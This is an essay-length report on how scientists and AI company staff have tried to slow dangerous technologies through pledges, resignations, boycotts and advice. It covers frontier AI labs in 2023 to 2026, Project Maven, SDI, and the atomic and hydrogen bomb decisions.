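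### Whistleblower protection in 2026

The law still gave staff little protection. Ordinary American whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, but the risks that worried the 2024 signers were not illegal. In August 2026, federal protections for AI whistleblowers were only proposals in Congress. California had included some in its 2025 AI safety law, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

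In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who cite the case and want stronger protection, argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

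Even much stronger whistleblower laws might not help people who only want to go slower. These laws protect employees who disclose danger or wrongdoing, and an engineer who says the next model should take another six months has disclosed neither. Support from colleagues probably matters more to that engineer than legal protection.

### Common knowledge and the July 2026 statement

John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each employee privately learned that most colleagues were worried, each might still assume that the others had not found out. A public list lets signers see each other's names and know that their colleagues and employers can see them too.

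Schulman also hoped that AI companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. A company can propose this more easily if it knows that its rivals' staff would welcome it. But the list only made it common knowledge that over a thousand people wanted tools for slowing down. It is unclear whether staff had been underestimating their colleagues' worry before the list, since researchers in the 2025 interviews said people at their companies regularly discussed self-improving AI.

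### A pledge that takes effect only if others join

A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed that staff go further than a statement and promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier AI company made the same promise. The post did not set K or N. Its provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

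Participants would sign the pledge with their real names, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless enough people joined. Until then, a website would show only the number of pledges at each company, with the companies' names disguised. Participants could see how close the pledge was to taking effect, and the public could see how many people were willing to make a sacrifice to slow AI down.

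A conditional pledge can succeed where the petition failed in Granovetter's altered group because nobody was willing to go second. Suppose those 100 people all work at one company, and their pledge takes effect at 50 signatures. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because they will not have to act unless at least 49 others do. Exactly 50 people have a threshold that low, so the pledge takes effect, and the other 50 then join one by one.

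Having to reach N at every company makes this much harder, because everyone is released from their pledge if any one company falls short. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs, and the post asks whether Western staff would still take part if the Chinese companies were left out. But one commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, which would make a year-long pause pointless without staff from xAI.

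The organisers would also have to confirm, without alerting employers, that each participant worked at one of the companies. The author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. Some could not afford months without pay. The initial survey, to find out which version of the pledge staff would accept, would probably need an ethics board's approval, so the organisers would need a university or similar partner.

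Even a pledge that attracted enough signatures might fail when it took effect, because people risk little by signing while the total is far from N, and nothing in the proposal would force them to keep their word. A walkout might also achieve less each year. When a commenter suggested that progress could depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, the author replied that companies still needed their researchers but that a walkout might not matter for much longer.

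The author could not lead the project at the time and offered it to anyone who wanted it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out two months later, had far more senior backing but did not commit its signers to stopping work.

### When caution is the local norm

Social pressure can also make people exaggerate their support for a slowdown. Miller describes a 1972 study of Vassar, then a college with a strongly liberal identity, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The most liberal students and faculty were also the most outspoken, so everyone else heard their views more often. Anthropic may be similar, and some of the many people there who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may have done so because it was expected.

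Robert O'Callahan, who signed the statement, rejects suggestions of ulterior motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he writes that he signed because he agreed with it and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. This is good evidence of his own motives but weaker evidence of the other signatories' motives, because people who put on an act in public tend to assume that everyone else's behaviour is genuine. That assumption is one of the main ways pluralistic ignorance arises.

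The anonymous signatures are more informative. Signing anonymously does little to impress colleagues, so conformity is a poor explanation for these signatures. They suggest that some supporters still saw a risk in being identified, although others may just have wanted to avoid press attention. If anonymous signatures were rarer at Anthropic than at Meta, that would suggest that supporters felt safer at Anthropic, but it would not show whether the named signatories were sincere.

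A survey of technical staff like the one outlined earlier could test this directly by letting a random half answer anonymously and telling the other half that colleagues would see their answers. Higher support in the anonymous half would mean that people were hiding their support, and lower support would mean that they were exaggerating it. The survey would also ask everyone to guess what share of their colleagues supported the slowdown. Guesses well below the anonymous result would point to the kind of pluralistic ignorance that keeps a majority quiet, and guesses well above it to the kind found at Vassar.

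The pollster would need to report each company's results separately. If staff at Anthropic exaggerate their support for slowing down and staff at Meta hide theirs, the two errors could cancel out in a combined figure, and everyone would seem to have answered candidly.

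## Resigning, refusing and being replaced

Practitioners who want to slow a technology can argue at work for a slower pace, or they can stop doing the work. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, as when an employee resigns or a customer switches supplier. Voice means staying and trying to change it by complaining, arguing or organising.

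The threat of exit can strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But Hirschman noticed that exit itself can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even as they lost freight to lorries, and he suspected the competition from lorries was part of the reason. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so managers no longer heard from the people most likely to complain. A laboratory whose most worried researchers resign could similarly lose its best advocates for slowing down.

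Hirschman also saw that exit is less of an escape when an organisation's failures affect everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society with bad state schools. A researcher who fears that AI could cause human extinction would face the same danger after leaving an AI company, and may decide to stay and try to reduce it.

### How a majority can disappear

Departures can change the balance of opinion in an organisation even if nobody in it changes their mind. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 60% of whom favour slowing down. Each year, 20% of the staff who favour slowing down leave, along with 5% of the others. The laboratory fills every vacancy, and 40% of its recruits favour slowing down.

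In the first year, 120 people who favour slowing down and 20 others leave. Of the 140 recruits who replace them, 56 favour slowing down. After that, 536 of the 1,000 staff favour slowing down.

| | Favour slowing down | Do not | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After one year | 536 | 464 | 54% |
| After two years | 481 | 519 | 48% |
| After three years | 434 | 566 | 43% |

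Supporters of slowing down lose their majority within two years. If the rates stay the same, their share of staff eventually settles at about 14%, far below the 40% among recruits, because the laboratory keeps losing supporters faster than other staff. Recruitment explains only part of the early fall. If supporters and other staff had both left at 14% a year, supporters would still have made up 53% of staff after three years.

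A pollster who surveyed the staff only in the third year would find that most did not want to slow down, and might wrongly conclude that most never had. Polling the whole profession would partly correct this error, as long as the people who left still worked in it.

The departure rates are invented, and AI companies don't publish real rates broken down by employees' opinions. But worried people appear to have moved between companies. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as Huamani of the Associated Press recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Such moves may partly explain why Anthropic's employees were much more likely than OpenAI's to sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

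### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat started working on the idea of an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939. He feared that Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler. In January 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb. He recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, that his main task at Los Alamos was to measure the gamma rays that accompany nuclear fission.

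That March, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him that a nuclear arms race could follow the war. In October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

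Security officers had meanwhile compiled a file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented. The laboratory's intelligence chief accepted this but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He therefore left without being able to object openly, and the colleagues who gave him a farewell party did not learn his reasons.

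In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explained why he thought other scientists had stayed on the bomb project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. These scientists wanted to put off any debate about the bomb's use until after the first test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the running, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

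If Rotblat was right, most of his colleagues did not want to stop, and only the third group fits the idea of a hidden preference for stopping. But he was writing some 40 years later and relying on conversations, many of them held long after the war. He could not ask his colleagues at the time because he had been ordered to keep quiet.

His departure had no visible effect on the work. Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear. That count may be too low, because Rotblat had to hide his reason behind a cover story, and anyone else who left for the same reason might have had to hide it too.

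Rotblat later moved into medical physics and spoke publicly about nuclear weapons. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed these weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

In 1985 American scientists tried refusing research funding as a group. Two years earlier President Ronald Reagan had proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drew up a pledge, reprinted by the American Physical Society, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

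Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, and this one fits his description well. The signers gave up a source of money but kept their jobs. As APS's *Interface with the Public* points out, they could have turned down the money quietly, so a main purpose of the pledge was to tell Congress and the public what they thought. John Kogut, one of its organisers, hoped that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider the programme and then cancel it.

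Signatures came quickly, with 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois signing by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* cited the organisers' figure that nearly 60% of all faculty in the 20 top-ranked departments had signed.

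SDI kept growing. The table uses figures from the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which later took over SDI's work. The US fiscal year begins the previous October, so the 1985 budget came before the pledge.

| Fiscal year | President's request ($bn) | Appropriation ($bn) | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |

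The budget was more than two and a half times as large in 1988 as in 1985. Kogut could still have claimed some success, because growth slowed from 100% in 1986 to about 14% the next year, and Congress cut the president's requests more deeply. It is hard to say how much the pledge contributed to this. About four years after Reagan's speech, Scribner wrote in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that studies by respected experts had shown the programme's limits and that many in Congress were less willing to support it. If Scribner was right, the scientists may have achieved more by explaining why the shield wouldn't work than by refusing to work on it.

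Refusing to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had little effect on its supply of researchers. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported that academics had already sent in close to 2,000 applications for SDI money by August 1985. Some applicants didn't much care about missile defence. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell electrical engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

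The pledge was also aimed at university researchers, while the people with the most power to slow the programme worked elsewhere and had the most to lose by refusing. An SDI official told Physics Today that very little of the programme's research was basic research, the kind that universities did. Much of the rest took place in government and industrial laboratories, where staff had little control over the source of their funding. For some of them, a pledge to refuse SDI money would have been close to a promise to resign. Organisers among them instead wrote a milder letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it by October 1986.

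Physicists' views may also have been closer to what happened than the pledge suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview a random sample of 549 APS members by telephone. They opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% and considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The physicists who signed the pledge were refusing to do research that most of their profession supported, at least at some level of spending.

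### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees got much further in 2018, at least for a time. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google had quietly won a contract for it in September 2017. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Nearly a dozen resigned.

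On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. It was worth $9 million, but Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Google also published AI principles in which it promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, though it did not promise to turn down all military work.

Employee protest, backed by a few resignations, had therefore changed Google's policy, but it did not stop Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work.

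By then the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. The data company Palantir became the main one and built the software platform that American forces now use to choose targets. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir "took over" from Google, because Amazon and Microsoft had also kept working on Maven. Either way, the Pentagon did not need any single supplier to match Google. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

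The protest may still have slowed Maven down. In 2021 an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance, saying that the victims would have lived if the military had been able to put AI on its drone cameras sooner. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether the software would have prevented that strike. But if he was right about the delay, Google's employees did slow the technology, though slowing a technology can lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

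Google's promise on AI weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. The company dropped it in February 2025, as reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In April 2026 more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. A day later Google confirmed a deal that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The company still acted on some objections, and two months earlier it had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

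About a seventh as many people signed in 2026 as in 2018. Some of the 2018 protesters may have left since, as the invented laboratory would suggest, but Google has published nothing that shows whether they did. By 2026 OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms, so Google's managers could also argue that a refusal would achieve less.

### "If I leave, someone else will do it"

People who have doubts about their work often give this reason for staying. As an argument it needs three premises:

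1. If I leave, my employer will fill my post, or another organisation will do the work.
2. My replacement will do the work about as well and about as soon.
3. I should leave only if doing so would change what happens to the technology.

If all three are true, there is no reason to leave. In a stronger version of the argument, the replacement would also care less about safety, so leaving would make things worse.

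When people or companies refuse to do the work, others can often replace them. The Strategic Defense Initiative had more applicants than it could fund, and the Pentagon had suppliers besides Google. A government can also create a new organisation to do the work, as the United States did when it founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952.

Replacement is much less reliable where talent is scarce. Suppose that only 100 people in the world can do a certain job and all of them have work. If one retires, the employer can hire from a rival, but the field is still one person short, however many times companies poach from one another. In practice the shortage raises pay, which eventually draws in someone new, so the field loses only the difference between what the two people contribute. That difference may be tiny for a junior programmer and large for one of the few people who know how to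 manage a huge training run. The field loses nothing if the person who resigns does the same work for a competitor.

The second premise will also become more accurate as AI systems take over more of the research.

Rotblat rejected the third premise. He wrote that he wanted to decide for himself how his work would be applied, and he chose medicine. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build a weapon has a reason to refuse even if refusing won't delay it. But that is a reason to avoid doing wrong oneself, and people who want to slow a technology need to know whether leaving will slow it.

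The stronger version is hard to reconcile with the second premise. An engineer can't consistently claim to make no difference because anyone could do the job, and also to make a vital difference by doing it more carefully, unless replacements would work as fast but with less caution. That may sometimes be true, but it needs evidence, because an engineer who enjoyed the work and the pay would want to believe it.

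An employer that can replace any one engineer who resigns may be unable to replace all of its engineers at once. If the many Los Alamos scientists whose main motive was fear of a German bomb had left with Rotblat, Groves would have had a much harder time finishing the bomb by the summer of 1945.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed how much power a group can have when nobody can replace it. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later about 90% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. They wrote that they might otherwise join him at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them jobs. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman and the company had agreed on his return under a largely new board.

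The staff won because their threat to leave was believable and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. So a lack of collective power among researchers doesn't explain why AI companies don't slow down. The one time nearly all the staff of a leading AI company threatened to leave, they did so to restore its chief executive.

The board had not said that it dismissed Altman to slow AI down, so signing the letter did not mean opposing a slowdown. Money is one likely reason why staff might use their power to bring him back but not to slow AI down. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Bringing Altman back protected the employees' wealth, which a long pause could reduce.

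Loyalty is another explanation for why employees signed. Hirschman used the word to mean an attachment to an organisation that makes its members try to fix it before they give up on it. Many employees had worked closely with Altman and believed in what they were building, and the board had told them little about why it had dismissed him. Loyal staff could reasonably have thought they were saving the company. Some probably signed because nearly everyone around them had.

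Equity and loyalty both gave employees a reason to sign, so we can't separate these motives from the letter alone. If new employees who owned little equity signed at the same rate as those with large holdings, money would be a weaker explanation. A proposal to slow down would be a better test, because someone loyal to the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity might support it even if it lowered the value of their own shares.

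The Microsoft offer also made this threat unusually easy to carry out. Staff could have left on Monday and continued the same research in new offices, so they were threatening to move the work, not to stop it. People who resign to slow AI down would defeat their purpose by taking a similar job at a competitor, so they have to give up their pay as well as their equity.

### Leaving Anthropic in 2026

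Public resignations over AI risk had become fairly common by 2026, but most of the criticism had targeted OpenAI. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised both companies. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

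Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. That belief is the stronger version of the replaceability argument, applied to a whole company. He also urged researchers elsewhere to use the moment to call for different conditions, and not to just keep working on the grounds that "it's happening anyway".

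Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems' reasoning, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but still have no reliable way to align them.

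Coxon differed from Hubinger and Marks mainly over whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. Staying gives Hubinger and Marks influence over safety research on some of the most capable models. It also means their skill and reputations help a company that, by their own account, is building something it doesn't know how to control.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If worried staff were leaving much faster than others, those who remained from each year's recruits should become less worried on average over time. His remark suggests this is not happening on a large scale, or that the earliest recruits were so worried that the effect hasn't yet shown. It is only one person's impression, and senior staff are not always the longest-serving.

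Coxon's departure also weakened voice less than Hirschman might have feared. Rotblat had to leave in silence, but Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, and prompted colleagues who were staying to speak more openly. Anthropic lost an internal critic, but the public heard three people from the company describe the danger in similar terms.

There is no sign that Coxon's departure slowed AI development. OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, and told reporters so on the day he posted. One researcher's departure would be unlikely to have a noticeable effect on a company of more than 5,000 people, even if he was very hard to replace.

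Equity could be keeping some of his former colleagues at Anthropic. When he left, the company was reportedly planning a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Employees who expect the listing to make them rich have a strong reason to wait for it, but leaving would cost them much less once they can sell their shares. If money is what keeps worried researchers there, resignations among them should rise after that point. If they stay, loyalty, interest in the work or a sincere belief that they are more useful inside would be better explanations.

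## When experts advise and others decide

Practitioners who stay in their jobs can advise the people who run the programme. This gives them influence over decisions, but whoever has the right to decide can go ahead even if every adviser objects. The physicist Isidor Rabi explained the difference in 1954, at a hearing on whether his colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Oppenheimer was a consultant, Rabi said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints parts of the hearing.

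Expert advice can also fail because it never reaches the person deciding. In 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb petitioned the president about its use, but an official filed the petition and the president never saw it. Four years later, a different group's objections to the hydrogen bomb did reach him, and he overruled them.

### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

In the spring of 1945 the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic weapons. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). When the news reached the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the physicist James Franck and six colleagues, including Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, wrote a reply in less than two weeks.

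Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science. They expected other countries to catch up in eight to ten years. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement to control nuclear weapons. They therefore recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

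The Franck Report argued that an early attack made even less sense if no agreement was possible. It said other countries would start racing as soon as they knew that the bomb worked, so the United States should put off even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead. This part of the report also recommended generous support for developing the bomb, so the report is not evidence that its authors wanted to stop building nuclear weapons.

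Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, sent the report to Stimson with a note that raised doubts about it but urged him to study it, as Burr (2005) recounts in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's scientific panel, along with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel gave advice opposite to the report's. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the committee that scientists disagreed and gave the reasons on each side. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it.

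Stimson's Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. Five days after that decision, his assistant, George Harrison, sent him a summary of Franck's arguments, including the case for a demonstration.

Giving scientists the power to decide might not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. The outcome would have depended on which scientists held that power, since the four on the panel, who were among the most senior in the project, favoured using the bomb.

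### What happened to the Szilard petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Harry Truman directly with a petition. The first version, dated 3 July, described atomic bombs as "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. It attracted 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it. He rewrote it to win more support, according to a note to Szilard (1945), *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final version of 17 July left out the passage about annihilating cities and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

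Howard Gest, who signed a version of the petition at the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later examined the originals in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted at least 67 signatures on an Oak Ridge version, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. He put the total for all versions at about 152.

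Secrecy kept these people from finding out how many others agreed with them. The army had banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. According to the journalist Peter Wyden, whom Gest quotes, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge because it hinted that the bomb was nearly ready. Szilard also sent copies to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition. Gest found no evidence that Szilard learned how many had signed at Oak Ridge. A physicist at Los Alamos who had doubts about bombing a city could easily have thought that few colleagues shared them.

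Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project. Nichols forwarded it to General Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued its order to use the bomb. Groves had it delivered to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Harrison filed it, and Truman, who was in Europe, never saw it.

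The officials who handled the petition also misdescribed the scientists' views. Nichols recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", and his covering letter claimed that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. He counted as supporters everyone in the Chicago poll who had voted for a "military demonstration". In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's former secretary, wrote that the petition had gone no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question and scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel. He described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the war at all, which was closer to the version Szilard had abandoned.

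Reading the petition might not have changed Truman's mind. Gest cites the memoirs of Clark Clifford, a presidential adviser, who recalled Truman saying that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. But Truman made that judgement without knowing that about 150 of the project's scientists had asked for some kind of warning or demonstration first.

Signing carried risks too. Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition circulated. The file that holds the petition's final version also contains two later lists that classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concluded that officials had probably drawn up the lists to retaliate.

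### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, in which hydrogen atoms join together, and adding more fuel makes the explosion larger. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons development. He responded to the news by urging his colleagues to consider an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super.

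The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight supported making it a high priority. The same report recommended studying ways to produce more bomb material and working harder to make atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members were not trying to slow nuclear weapons work in general.

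Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared that a weapon with no limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if attacked with one. They also thought the country could set an example of restraint by refusing to build it.

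Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate minority annex, in which they called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say publicly that starting to develop such a weapon was wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors. The committee had explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so a country that kept a promise not to test would have struggled to build a reliable Super.

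The commissioners would normally have taken responsibility for a new type of weapon after consulting the Defense Department. But their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), explained in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that they thought the consequences of this one were so great that they had a duty to put the question to Truman. They sent him the advisers' report with their own memorandum, which recorded a three-to-two split against going ahead. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, pointed out that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

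Other scientists wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence and Luis Alvarez came from Berkeley to lobby in Washington, and the commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Teller had believed since at least 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by a few years but not prevent it.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman a letter rebutting the advisers in detail. He accused them of contradicting themselves by calling the Super uniquely terrible while arguing that ordinary atomic bombs could do its job. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. He also asked why one large explosion was any less moral than many small ones that did the same damage.

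A bomb that destroys 1,000 square miles adds little military power if the enemy has only two or three cities large enough to require it, and McMahon admitted that this was roughly true of the Soviet Union. The bomb can still be a new danger to everyone once several countries have it, so these two claims contradict each other less than he thought. His objection to the proposed pledge was stronger. The United States had insisted on inspection for atomic weapons since 1946, so it would have been odd to accept a promise without inspection for a much larger weapon.

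| Who | Advice to Truman or his officials in autumn 1949 |
|---|---|
| Six of the General Advisory Committee | Never build the Super, whatever the Soviets do |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite other countries to pledge the same |
| Three commissioners | Do not develop it at this time, and explain why in public |
| Two commissioners (Dean and Strauss) | Approach the Soviets in secret about controlling such weapons, then develop it if that fails and the military agrees |
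| Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) | Find out whether it works, because a Soviet monopoly "would be intolerable" |
| McMahon | Build it urgently, and offer to give it up under an enforceable system of control |

### Truman's order

Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and Lilienthal to advise him as a special committee. They recommended finding out whether the weapon was technically feasible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Truman accepted the recommendation on 31 January 1950. In a letter now in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and left the Commission and the Defense Department to decide together the scale and pace of the work.

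The order sounded more cautious than it was, because finding out whether a hydrogen bomb worked meant building one. The General Advisory Committee had already told the government that it could not explore the weapon "without developing it and proof-firing it". NSC 68, a review of American strategy from the same year as the order, quotes the special committee's concern about whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test.

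Scientists could still have refused to take part. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme needed the scientific community's support, which was doubtful unless its leaders backed the programme. But the support came, and few of the advisers who had argued against the weapon refused to work on it. Fermi had called it evil and lost the argument three months later, yet in the summer of 1950 he was at Los Alamos working on its calculations. The Korean War had begun that June, which made refusal harder.

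### "Technically sweet"

The design that the advisers had rejected in 1949 was poor. An atomic bomb was meant to heat part of a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until that part began to fuse and the reaction spread through the rest. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the design would need far more tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and that even then the reaction would probably die out.

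In early 1951 Ulam suggested using the atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned, since dense fuel reacts much faster. Teller saw that X-rays from the atomic bomb could do the compressing before the blast tore the device apart. The Teller-Ulam design convinced almost everyone who understood it, and in June 1951 Oppenheimer and other members of his committee supported pursuing it. On 1 November 1952 Los Alamos tested a device of this design in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

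Oppenheimer explained at his 1954 security hearing why he had changed his view of the hydrogen bomb. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could also argue that they did not want it. The 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". When scientists see something technically sweet, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

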